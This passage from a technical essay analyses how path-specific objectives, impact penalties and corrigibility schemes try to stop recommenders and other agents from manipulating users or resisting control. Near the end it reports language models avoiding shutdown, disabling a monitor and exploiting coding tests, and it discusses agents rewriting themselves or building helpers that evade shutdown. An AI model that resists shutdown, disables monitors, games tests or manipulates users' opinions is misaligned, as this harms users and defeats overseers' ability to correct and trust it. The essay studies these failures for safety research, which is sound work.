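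This test favoured the methods in one respect, because the researchers knew which trait they had planted and could build a detector for it from pairs of responses with and without the trait. They also tried the methods on features that Dolci, a widely used preference dataset, teaches by itself, including compliance with harmful requests. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, subtracting a score from the reward was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without also raising refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompts brought no consistent improvement. Steering the preferred responses towards refusal weakened the steering vector's effect, perhaps because the model learned to work around it. Steering the rejected responses instead worked better.

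Filtering also removed only part of the effect. The researchers removed examples of questionable fan fiction from the preference data, but training still made the model somewhat more inclined to write it. They suspect that related examples in the data were responsible. In general, training a model on text that developers grade can also change the text it writes that they don't grade.

### When subtraction is not a cut

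Subtracting $\lambda s_u$ leaves the original path in place, whereas a path-specific objective cuts it. The subtraction also adds a second path from the feature through the detector to the reward, so the incentive disappears only if the two paths cancel.

For example, suppose people value completeness at 2 points and do not care about length, but the reward model adds 1 point for a long answer. An exact detector gives 1 to long answers and 0 to short ones. A mixed detector, built from data in which long answers were usually complete, gives half a point for length and half a point for completeness.

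| Answer | Reward model's score | Exact detector, λ = 1 | Exact detector, λ = 4 | Mixed detector, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and incomplete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long and incomplete | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Short and complete | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Long and complete | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

With the exact detector and $\lambda=1$, the scores match what people value. The mixed detector also removes the reward for length, but it halves the reward for completeness. With $\beta=1$, training then multiplies the odds of a complete answer by 2.7 instead of 7.4.

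When $\lambda$ is 4, a short, incomplete answer scores higher than a long, complete one. Short, complete answers still score highest, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that such answers are rare. A language model that cannot write them will learn to give short, incomplete answers instead.

Even an exact detector fails if the value of a feature depends on something else. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which should be higher for a summary than for a story, so no single $\lambda$ suits both. Subtraction failed for the two-post recommender for the same reason.

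Mixed detectors also occur in real training. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting in the model's responses, such as bold text, they usually reduced others too, such as tables and emojis. Simple linear classifiers detected elaborate style in general. Detectors based on narrower internal features had fewer side effects but also reduced the formatting less. Sycophancy was harder to reduce than formatting. Raising $\lambda$ only brought it back to roughly its level before preference training, which was already high, and a very large $\lambda$ lowered accuracy on general tasks without reducing sycophancy further.

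A better detector comes from comparing responses that differ only in the unwanted feature. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to school maths problems, averaging about 171 words, and had a language model pad them to about 477 words. The average difference between a reward model's activations on the two sets gives a direction for length with correctness held fixed. Removing the component of the activations along this direction made the reward model score short and long correct solutions more similarly, without lowering its accuracy. The method also worked for a bias against expressions of uncertainty, but not for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues think this is because sycophancy is entangled with signs of quality and with other biases, so removing one direction may only redirect it.

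They also found that earlier corrections for length bias had gone too far. An older reward model favoured long solutions, as expected, but several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that preference, penalised length so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows that a strong enough correction can reverse a training incentive. Without any correction, the reward favoured short responses, and the model's responses became 35% shorter. With two intermediate corrections, their length changed by −4% and +13%. The full correction was meant to remove the relation between length and reward among correct responses and among incorrect ones, but with it the responses became 34% longer.

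Developers who train models to give shorter answers face a related problem. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that adding a plain length penalty to a reward for correct answers often makes a model perform worse. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), a brevity bonus that also applied to wrong answers gave short wrong answers nearly as much reward as long correct ones. Restricting the bonus to correct answers made the model more accurate and more concise.

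## How the agent can still influence the variable

An agent that gains nothing by changing a variable may still change it while pursuing something else. In the two-post recommender, the calm post scored higher under the cut objective because moderate users clicked on it 50% of the time and on the inflaming post 40% of the time. Suppose instead that moderate users click on the inflaming post 60% of the time. With opinions held at moderate, the inflaming post now scores 0.6 and the calm post 0.5, so the agent shows the inflaming post and every user turns extreme, just as under the original click objective.

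The agent would show the same post even if opinions could not change, so the extra clicks from extreme users do not affect its choice. The shift in opinion is a side effect, an influence that contributes nothing to the agent's objective. But the users still end up at least as extreme as if the agent had been optimising to change their opinions.

Cutting the pathway changes the agent's behaviour only where influencing the variable means giving up some other reward. In the original example, the agent had to give up 0.1 clicks among moderate users to make them extreme, and only the later gain made that worthwhile. With the new click rate, it gives up nothing by doing so. Farquhar and colleagues describe a realistic case in which the content that most interests a user, given her current world-view, would also radicalise her. If every available post changes opinions, the agent will change them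 whatever it shows.

Holtman gives an example in which an agent can still change a user's opinion after the cut. A recommender plans a chain of five posts, and the user leaves as soon as she doesn't click on one. She clicks on a cat post 50% of the time and on a first panda post 40% of the time, but once she has read a panda post she clicks on every later panda post. Five cat posts get about 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so an ordinary agent shows pandas. The cut holds her opinion of pandas constant when scoring the posts, so five panda posts score only 0.66 and the agent shows cats. But if she clicked on a first panda post 60% of the time, the panda posts would score 1.38 even with the cut, and the agent would show them and turn her into a panda enthusiast as a side effect.

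### A stand-in for the cut variable

In these examples the agent has an accurate model. Farquhar and colleagues also point to a problem that Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised in 2021. An agent may systematically influence a delicate variable without having an incentive to do so if the variable carries information about the utility.

In Armstrong and Gorman's example, an agent in a mobile game picks each new player's first opponent and earns whatever the player then spends on weapons. A player who loses to someone with a flashy weapon comes to overrate it and buys it. The designers therefore treat the player's ranking of the weapons as delicate, and score each match by what she would buy if her ranking had not changed.

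This works if the two possible opponents carry equally good swords, one plain and the other flashy and expensive. The player learns that swords are useful from either match, and only her ranking of the two swords depends on which opponent she meets. If that ranking is held constant, she buys the cheaper sword in both cases, so the agent gains nothing by matching her with the opponent who carries the flashy one.

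In a variant of the example, an equally good but expensive mace replaces the flashy sword. The longsword costs 5 and the mace costs 20. A player who sees a mace in use also begins to learn how to use one, so the match changes both her ranking and her knowledge of the game.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's knowledge | Player's ranking | Spending, if rankings decide it | Spending, if knowledge decides it |
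|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword skills | Original | 5 | 5 |
| Mace | Mace skills | Overrates the mace | 20 | 20 |
| Mace, with the ranking held constant | Mace skills | Original | 5 | 20 |

Both explanations fit the data perfectly, because the data contain only the first two rows. The edited objective depends on the third row, which never occurs. If the agent's model attributes spending to rankings, the two opponents tie. If it attributes spending to knowledge, the mace opponent scores 20 and the agent goes on matching players with it. The agent does this even though it has no instrumental control incentive on the ranking, which the edited model holds constant.

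Whether the agent is making a mistake depends on why people buy maces. If skill with a mace really leads them to buy one, the path through knowledge is genuine and is not forbidden. If only the ranking matters, knowledge is a proxy for the ranking in the model, and the agent is still rewarded for manipulation, with the effect attributed to knowledge.

The two-post recommender has the same weakness if its model is learned from logs, which contain no cases of a moderate user seeing an inflaming post. Even a model that includes opinion could attribute the extra clicks to the post alone, and so predict 0.9 for that case instead of 0.4.

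Larger datasets usually contain a few of the missing cases, but the people in those cases may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are, so her ranking stays the same, and who buys the mace because she likes how it looks. Suppose 1,000 players meet the mace opponent and only five keep their original ranking, four of them artists who buy the mace. A model that relies on these five will score the mace opponent at 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 for every player.

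An experiment could solve this problem, unlike that of the recanting witness. The company could publish the weapons' win rates after some of the matches. Players who had met the mace would keep their new skills but might correct their ranking. Their purchases would then fill in the third row, provided the win rates affected purchases only through the ranking.

### What each side concedes

Armstrong and Gorman criticised a design by Carey and colleagues in which a recommender scores posts by the clicks they would get if users' opinions had not changed. Everitt, who worked on that design, agreed that an agent with no control incentive over a variable can still influence it, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. He defended the concept as a description of the agent's subgoals, because influencing a variable can be a means to utility only if the graph has a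 path through that variable. He and his co-authors added the word "instrumental" to the name to distinguish such subgoals from control as a side effect. Armstrong thought the danger went beyond side effects, since the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Everitt acknowledged that there might be subtleties here.

Holtman objected to how Armstrong and Gorman drew the game. Their diagram has no direct arrow from the choice of opponent to spending, although a player who loses all her possessions in a match will have to buy replacements. It also has no arrow between knowledge and rankings, although the argument depends on the two being related. He argued that once the designers have drawn knowledge as a separate variable, they can hold it constant too.

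He conceded that each variable the designers hold constant leaves the agent with fewer ways to raise spending, and that if they hold enough of them constant, they might as well choose opponents at random. He also agreed that the agent can still influence rankings, and he prefers to say that the cut "suppresses" an incentive.

He also doubts that the design is practical, because it requires knowing a user's original opinions. A platform could learn how each post affects unchanged opinions by using data from only one post per user, but that would discard most of its data.

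The theorem about control incentives still holds, because it concerns an agent that plans in a given model. But the data may not determine the model, and Holtman's remedy works only for stand-ins the designers have thought of.

### Incentives that training hides or reveals

The training method can also lead an agent to influence the variable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive "hidden" when a learner behaves as if it were absent, and show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a seemingly harmless change to training can reveal such an incentive.

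In one test, a learner predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero. The intended answer is zero for both. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. If the variances are 1 and $\sigma^2$, predicting zero for both gives an average squared error of $1+\sigma^2$ per step. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number has an error of about 1.25 on it and none on the second, so this unintended strategy has a lower total error whenever $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25.

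Ordinary training adjusts each prediction using only its own error, not its effect on the next step, so the learners did not manipulate the variable. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst of many copies with the best, and kept the same measure of success. With large populations, the learners often did manipulate the variable.

In another test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point at the next step. An agent trained to maximise only its present reward should defect, and simple training produced agents that did, but population-based training often made them cooperate. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes led to cooperation too, even without selection between copies. From one starting point, the agent ended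 up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Because the agent usually repeats its last move, most of its cooperative moves follow earlier cooperation, so it overestimates the value of cooperating.

The proposed remedy is context swapping. Several learners train in separate copies of the environment and move to a different copy at every step, so a learner that prepares a favourable state leaves it to another learner. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. Small populations with frequent selection still showed some of it, with agents cooperating up to 20% of the time.

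### The simulated recommender

Context swapping did not work in a more complicated setting, the simulated recommender that Farquhar and colleagues later used to test their baselines. Let $g_x$ be the loyalty of users of type $x$, which determines how often they visit, and $W_{x,y}$ their interest in articles of type $y$. Whenever the recommender puts an article of type $y$ at the top of the page for such a user, the simulation sets

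$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,y}, \qquad W_{x,y} \leftarrow W_{x,y} + 0.003,$$

and then rescales that user type's interests so that their squares add up to 1.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with selection for accuracy and 20 without, training 20 recommenders in each trial. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. The extra change appeared only at accuracies above 60%, which suggests that a recommender must be fairly good before it can exploit the incentive.

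Context swapping had no clear effect on this drift. The copies of the environment start with the same users but diverge over time. A recommender that moves to a new copy therefore serves users whom other recommenders have influenced, and the best recommendations for them may be different.

Farquhar and colleagues tested context swapping alongside their baselines in this simulation, with 20 environments and 2,000 steps per run. At first it seemed to slow the drift in preferences, as the baselines did, but only because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences drifted further.

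They explain the failure by treating context swapping as a restricted kind of policy baseline, in which the other learners supply the counterfactual world. Each learner returns to the same copy of the environment after a full rotation, so swapping weakens its incentive to influence the variable but doesn't remove it. The copies also become less alike over time, whereas a proper baseline restarts from the current state at each decision.

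None of the methods stopped the drift. Even random recommendations cause some, because no policy leaves a user's interests unchanged under the update rule. For example, suppose a user has interests of 0.8 and 0.6 in two types of article, and the step is raised from 0.003 to 0.1 to make the change visible. Showing her favourite type twice sharpens her tastes, changing her interests to 0.86 and 0.51. Showing each type once, starting with her favourite, evens them out to 0.79 and 0.62. An accurate recommender shows people what they already like, so it sharpens their tastes even when it isn't rewarded for doing so.

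### Stability

Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the variable to be stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Removing the incentive to influence a delicate variable leads to a safe outcome only if the variable is stable.

Some variables are easy to change deliberately but hard to change by accident. The paper compares them to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. A similar example from computer security is a program that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their files. This protects them from accidents but not from an attacker, who can type the same words. A path-specific objective is meant for such variables because it removes the agent's incentive to change them deliberately, though the agent could still change them by accident.

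One example of ordinary behaviour with a bad result shows that a variable is unstable, but proving stability is much harder. If an agent can harm a variable deliberately, an agent with no incentive to harm it might take the same actions for other reasons. The inflaming post with a click rate of 0.6 is an example. Nobody can therefore prove that a manipulable variable is stable under every possible behaviour. Designers can at most show that harmful actions are rare among those the agent is likely to take, which depends on the agent, the setting and its other goals.

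Farquhar and colleagues suggest two kinds of variable that may be stable enough. One is a system that engineers can isolate, such as the hardware that computes a reward. The other is a system that already withstands pressure from many directions. They offer political beliefs as a possible example, since most people can think critically about competing influences.

### Evidence from a real feed

A field experiment on the social media platform X gives some evidence for this guess and some against it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023.

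Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on current issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president positively. On an index of all such attitudes, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change, so political identity was stable over this period, in the sense that it hardly moved, even though opinions on particular issues shifted.

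Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the algorithm's lasting influence on whom people follow. It led users to follow conservative activists, and users who turned it off kept following the accounts they had already found. The same mechanism may explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. However, the two groups on X had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so unmeasured differences between them may account for some of the asymmetry.

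A recommender can also influence a user's opinions by changing which accounts she follows. The list of those accounts would normally belong to the ordinary part of the state, and it keeps influencing her opinions long after the recommendation that changed it. An edited model that cuts only the arrow from posts to opinions would leave this route intact. Switching the recommender off for a few weeks would not show a platform what its users would naturally think, because they would still be following the accounts the recommender had led them to.

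The experiment measured the algorithm's influence on people's opinions, but it does not show whether the algorithm had an incentive to change them. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. A system that merely promotes popular posts could shift opinions as a side effect if those posts lean one way. Gauthier and colleagues also note that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

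### Evidence from chatbots

Chatbots can change people's preferences without being instructed to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to spend five minutes describing a recent emotional experience to a chatbot or another person. The chatbot's only instructions were to be supportive and empathetic. People who talked to a chatbot became more willing to choose one afterwards, including those who had asked for a human but got a chatbot.

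A second part of the research, done with OpenAI, followed 981 people who talked to a chatbot every day for 28 days. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. The instructions didn't reward this shift, so it looks like a side effect of good support. However, the models' earlier training might have favoured responses that keep people coming back.

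Such effects vary in how long they last. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of up to ten minutes with a language model moved people's stated priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, compared with AI output they could not interact with. The shift had receded by the next task. An effect this brief can still matter, because people often consult a chatbot while making a decision. It could also distort a baseline if a system asks users about their values during a conversation that has just shifted those values.

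Deliberate influence can last longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a chatbot designed to persuade produced directed, lasting changes in moral values, largely without people's awareness. If the accounts that X users kept following were a side effect, side effects can persist too. The experiments also measured different values in different ways, so they don't establish that deliberate influence persists and side effects fade, as a stable variable would require.

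### Incentives to have an impact

An instrumental control incentive does not cover side effects, so Carey defines a broader concept that does. Choose a baseline policy $\pi'$, a measure of distance $\delta$ and a threshold $c>0$. There is an impact incentive on a variable $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ moves it further than $c$ from its baseline value on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(W_\pi, W_{\pi'})\big] > c,$$

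where $W_\pi$ and $W_{\pi'}$ are the values of $W$ under the two policies with the same noise. The definition asks only whether good performance goes together with a change in $W$, and ignores whether the change helps.

In the two-post recommender, let the distance be 1 if a user's opinion differs from what it would have been after a calm post, and 0 otherwise. When moderate users click on the inflaming post 40% of the time, the agent with the cut objective shows the calm post and the impact is 0. When they click on it 60% of the time, the impact is 1 for every user.

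A graph admits an impact incentive on $W$ if and only if it has directed paths from the decision to $W$ and from the decision to some utility. If the decision cannot affect $W$, then $W$ is the same under all policies. If the decision cannot affect utility, then every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which has no impact. If both paths exist, a model in which every variable on these paths copies the decision has an impact incentive.

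An impact incentive requires a path from the decision to $W$ and a path from the decision to the utility, but these may share only the decision. A control incentive requires a single path that runs through $W$ to the utility. Cutting that path in the edited model therefore removes the control incentive but leaves an impact incentive possible, because real posts still affect real opinions. To rule out an impact incentive from the graph alone, designers would have to prevent the agent's actions from affecting the variable or make the agent's utility independent of its actions.

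Carey also warns that the line between a control incentive and a side effect depends on what one counts as the agent. A Q-learner estimates the total reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole learner is the agent, it influences the next state to obtain reward, so it may have a control incentive on that state. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its utility is that estimate, which does not depend on the state that actually follows, so its influence on that state is a side effect. Both descriptions fit the same learner, and its influence may be just as finely tuned to the reward in either case.

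### Penalising impact

Designers who worry about side effects can penalise them directly, by having the agent maximise

$$U - \lambda\,\delta(W, W'),$$

where $W'$ is the baseline value of the variable and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The agent's utility now depends on $W$, so the penalty gives it an instrumental control incentive to hold the variable near its baseline.

Adding a third, soothing post shows what this can lead to. Everyone starts out moderate, and the news turns one user in ten extreme after a calm post but none after a soothing one. Users click on the soothing post 45% of the time, whatever their opinion. Moderate users click on the inflaming post 60% of the time, and the other rates are as before. The last two columns use a penalty with $\lambda = 1$.

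| Post | Users extreme afterwards | Real clicks | Cut objective | Penalty for leaving today's opinion | Penalty for leaving the opinion that would follow a calm post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Inflaming | 100% | 0.90 | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Soothing | 0% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The agent with the cut objective shows the inflaming post and makes everyone's opinions extreme. Both penalties prevent this, but they lead the agent to show different posts. If the penalty measures distance from today's opinions, the agent shows the soothing post to keep the news from changing anyone's mind. If it measures distance from the opinions people would have held after a calm post, the agent shows the calm post and lets the news affect their opinions.

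Some designers would welcome the soothing post. Krueger and colleagues would often object to it, because good arguments and evidence also change people's minds, and an agent with an incentive to preserve a user's preferences might hide a good argument from that user. Having such an incentive is different from having no incentive to change the preferences.

Carey recommends choosing between the methods according to the source of the worry. If the danger is that the recommender will manipulate people on purpose, a path-specific objective removes the motive and still lets users discover new interests. If the designers know how the variable ought to behave and want to protect it from anyone's influence, a penalty is more suitable. For example, they may want a recommender to suppress posts from political activists who are trying to draw users into extremism, which an agent that is indifferent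 to users' opinions has no reason to do.

A penalty that compares each user with her counterfactual self raises the same identification problems as a path-specific objective. Carey suggests comparing the distribution of opinions under the agent's policy with the distribution under the baseline, since experiments can measure both. This version is easier to compute but doesn't detect changes that cancel out. If a recommender made one moderate user extreme for every extreme user it made moderate, the two distributions would be identical and the agent would incur no penalty, however many users' opinions it had changed.

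## What is guaranteed, and on which assumptions

The main theorem about path-specific objectives describes a model, and it applies to a running system only under further assumptions. In the edited model, the action cannot affect the cut variable $Z$, so for any alternative decision $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal U_{Z_d}\mid c]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal U\mid c]$$

in every context $c$. An agent that is optimal for the edited objective thus has no instrumental control incentive on $Z$ in the edited model. The equation holds for poor policies too, so it does not depend on how capable the agent is.

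Extreme users still click more in the real environment, and the proof does not change that. Choosing among several recommenders by their real clicks would therefore again reward influencing users' opinions.

### A missing arrow

Carey gives two graphs that fit the same data but differ in their incentives. A decision $D$ is 0 or 1, and a variable $W$ copies it. In the first graph, both affect the utility, which is $W + D$. In the second, the arrow from $W$ to the utility is missing, and the utility is $2D$. With either graph, under any policy, the designers see either $D = W = 0$ and a utility of 0, or $D = W = 1$ and a utility of 2.

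Suppose the agent chooses $D = 1$ while $W$ stays at 0. The utility falls to 1 in the first graph, so the agent has a control incentive on $W$, but it stays at 2 in the second graph, so the agent has none. Designers who drew the second graph when the first was true would see no path to cut. They could discover the mistake with an experiment that sets $W$ directly, but only if they thought to run it.

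Designers may struggle to get the graph from the agent itself. Carey discusses a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which implies that an agent must know the causal structure of its environment if it performs well under a wide enough range of interventions. But he points out that real systems are not that general, and that their knowledge is spread over thousands or millions of weights that are hard to read. The theorem also covers only knowledge about interventions, so there is less reason to expect an agent to know the answers to nested counterfactuals.

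### Measuring the wrong thing

The designers also have to measure the variable that is harmed. Suppose a platform measures opinions with a survey. The inflaming post makes every user's opinion extreme, but three in ten users still give moderate answers. To score the inflaming post for a moderate user, the platform's model relies on people who saw it and gave moderate answers. These people actually hold extreme opinions and click 90% of the time. The inflaming post therefore scores 0.9 and the calm one 0.5, so the agent shows the inflaming post. As the theorem guarantees, the agent has no control incentive on the survey answer, but it still makes the user's opinion extreme.

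Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs are hard to observe. If part of the delicate variable is hidden, the designers must also cut every path to the hidden part. The agent then can't compute its own score, but the designers can if they know the hidden part, for example because they wrote the simulator.

### A baseline within reach

The theorem fails if the action can affect the baseline, even indirectly. Suppose one agent chooses posts for two users, Ann and Ben, who both start out moderate. To score Ann's post, the designers replace her opinion with Ben's real opinion, and to score Ben's post, they use Ann's. Neither post can then affect the opinion used to score it.

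If both see calm posts, the scores total 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. If only Ben sees an inflaming post, Ann's calm post scores 0.3 because Ben is now extreme, and Ben's post scores 0.4, for a total of 0.7. If both see inflaming posts, the total is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. The agent inflames both because each user's opinion raises the other's score.

### A policy that learned something else

Training rewards a policy for doing well on the edited objective, but the policy may have learned a different goal that did equally well in training. Suppose engineers train the recommender on visitors who leave before their opinions can change. These visitors click on calm posts 50% of the time and on inflaming ones 40% of the time, so real clicks and the edited objective favour the same post. A recommender that had learned to maximise real clicks would behave perfectly in training, but with users who stay longer, it would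 show the inflaming post and get 0.9.

Recent evidence from large models is mixed, and it concerns shutdown rather than path-specific objectives. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and continued to further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that put shutdown above everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

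A team at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once they knew how to shut themselves down. They also stopped when they learned that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. Confusion about conflicting instructions may therefore explain much of the original result. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that the experiment used one task, in which continuing harmed nobody. But small changes in wording had large effects that would be hard to predict from the training objective.

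Hudson gave language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor would shut down any model whose reasoning revealed this plan. When told that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time. This fell to 1% when the prompt gave them a goal produced by the corrigibility transformation. They still exploited the tests in about 92% of cases, since the transformation leaves the original goal in place. Hudson expects training to instil the new goal more firmly than a prompt does, but has not tested this on language models.

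One of Hudson's theorems covers an agent that mistakenly learns to value the reward signal itself instead of the actions the signal was meant to encourage. Such an agent still gains nothing by tampering with the signal, because the reward arrives after the agent chooses an action but before the action takes effect. The theorem assumes that the agent still cares only about its immediate reward, so it does not cover an agent that has learned to plan for later rewards.

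### When tomorrow's agent disagrees

Even an agent that pursues the right objective may not follow its own plan. It plans today as if users' opinions will be at their baseline tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes it responds to the opinions users actually have.

Suppose the recommender works for two days and uses each day's current opinions as the baseline. Everyone starts moderate, and opinions change only overnight. Because of a news story, moderate users click on the inflaming post 55% of the time today, but the rate will return to 40% tomorrow. With opinions held at moderate, the best plan is an inflaming post today and a calm one tomorrow, for a score of 0.55 + 0.5 = 1.05.

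The inflaming post makes everyone's opinions extreme overnight. Tomorrow's agent takes these opinions as its new baseline and shows another inflaming post, which gets 0.9 clicks. That second post is worth 0.4 under today's objective, less than the calm post.

Economists call this time inconsistency. *Who Are I* (2021) describes three responses that Strotz distinguished in the 1950s. A person may fail to notice the inconsistency, bind their future self to the plan, or plan around what that future self will do. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) gives the example of someone who would rather clean their room tomorrow but knows that they will put it off again. They might promise a roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty, or clean half of it today. The recommender has the same options:

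| Response | Today's post | Tomorrow's post | Value by today's objective | Real clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not notice | Inflaming | Inflaming | 0.95 (expected 1.05) | 1.45 |
| Plans around tomorrow's agent | Calm | Calm | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Binds tomorrow's agent | Inflaming | Calm | 1.05 | 0.85 |

The agent that plans around its future self has a control incentive on opinion. It shows a calm post today to keep users moderate, so that tomorrow's agent will also show one. If the users had started out extreme, the agent would have had the same reason to keep them extreme, so keeping them moderate may only look like good behaviour.

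The theorem applies to an agent that does not notice that its later decisions will respond to users' real opinions. Farquhar and colleagues' edited model supplies the baseline opinion to everything that depends on opinion, including those later decisions, so the agent expects its future self to see moderate users. If the designers corrected this false expectation, they would open a path from today's post to the real opinion, then to tomorrow's post, and finally to tomorrow's clicks.

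Current-reward optimisation involves the same choice, since only an agent that accounts for the inconsistency has a reason to preserve its reward function. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent may also have a reason to change the function if the user's reaction would reveal something useful about the world. They suggest that which kind of agent results may depend on the training algorithm. Q-learning may naturally produce agents that ignore the inconsistency, while some versions of SARSA, a related method that learns from the actions the agent goes on to take, may produce agents that account for it.

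### Rewriting itself

An agent that can bind its future self may do so by changing its own code. A decision rule is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it would not choose to replace it. In the discussion of *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, Taylor worried that an agent that updates its odds on the shutdown button would not be reflectively stable.

For example, suppose people show signs of reaching for the button half the time. They press it 90% of the time after a sign and 10% of the time otherwise. Making paperclips earns 12 if nobody presses the button, shutting down earns 10 if somebody does, and anything else earns 0. An agent that updates its odds of a press based on these signs shuts down after a sign and otherwise makes paperclips.

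Before the agent sees whether there is a sign, it assigns a press a probability of one half and treats the press as unrelated to anything it will see. It therefore values shutting down after a sign at 5 and making paperclips at 6.

| Future behaviour | Value by the agent's present odds | Real average |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the odds at one half and always makes paperclips | 6 | 6 |
| Updates the odds and responds to signs | 5.5 | 9.9 |

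The agent would give up as much as half a point to rewrite itself so that it ignores the signs, although this change would lower its real average by 3.9.

### Building helpers

An agent may also hand work to other agents. Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to build only helpers and successors that also obey shutdown commands. An agent with utility indifference would not accept even a small loss of utility to ensure this, just as it would not accept one for safer machine software. Armstrong's original version avoids this failure but takes bad bets.

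Telling the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what would create a different problem, because it might use enormous resources to keep checking that it could still shut down.

A path-specific recommender has a similar weakness. Suppose it needs a helper to write headlines. Moderate users click on a plain headline 51% of the time and on an alarming one 50% of the time, but the alarming headline makes them more extreme, and they then click 90% of the time. A ready-made helper maximises real clicks, so it writes alarming headlines. A helper with the cut objective writes plain ones but requires extra resources worth 0.02 clicks per user.

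With users' opinions held at moderate, the ready-made helper scores 0.50 and the other helper scores 0.51 − 0.02 = 0.49. The recommender picks the ready-made helper, which has the incentive the designers removed from the recommender. If moderate users clicked on alarming headlines only 40% of the time, the recommender would pick the other helper. Cutting the pathway therefore protects opinions from a helper only when the helper's way of influencing them reduces clicks among users whose opinions stay the same.

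### Proposals for passing the property on

Three later proposals claim that an agent's successors will also accept shutdown. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that the agent has an "emergent incentive" to protect its reward function, which contains the shutdown behaviour, and will therefore build successors that share it. It argues that agents would also avoid building unstoppable helpers, but allows that something might neutralise this incentive and suggests extra safeguards. The argument about successors depends on a control incentive over the reward function, an incentive designers try to remove when they expect to correct the function later.

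Hudson extends the corrigibility transformation so that the agent can refuse updates on behalf of all the agents it creates, and is rewarded as if it had refused them. The agent is also penalised for creating any agent that does not pass corrigibility on. The penalty is larger than the range of possible values, so no benefit can outweigh it. For example, if values run from 0 to 10, the penalty might be 11. Building an unrestricted helper worth 10 would score −1, so the agent does the work itself, which scores 6.

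The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. As a short-term approximation, Hudson suggests listing actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. But an agent can also create a helper without any training, by writing a prompt for an existing model. If that action is missing from the list, the agent collects the full 10. The theorem's claim that performance does not suffer is also relative to an agent that already faces the penalty. Compared with the original goal, the agent in this example loses 4.

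*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* defines agents so that any new agent they start inherits their safety values. The proof therefore assumes inheritance. The paper also shows that, without this assumption, no program can decide for every modified agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Somebody could build an agent that violates corrigibility exactly when a given program halts, so a program that could decide this for every agent would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. However, an efficient check is possible over a limited number of steps.

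The paper's theorem for many steps also has a demanding condition. Let $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \alpha_3 > \alpha_4$ be the weights on the four safety values, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, which sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to one now. The theorem requires three safety margins to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is at least the sum of the four weights and therefore more than $4\alpha_4$. But one of the margins is at most $\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if

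$$\alpha_4 > \frac{8\alpha_4\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{which means}\quad \gamma < \tfrac19.$$

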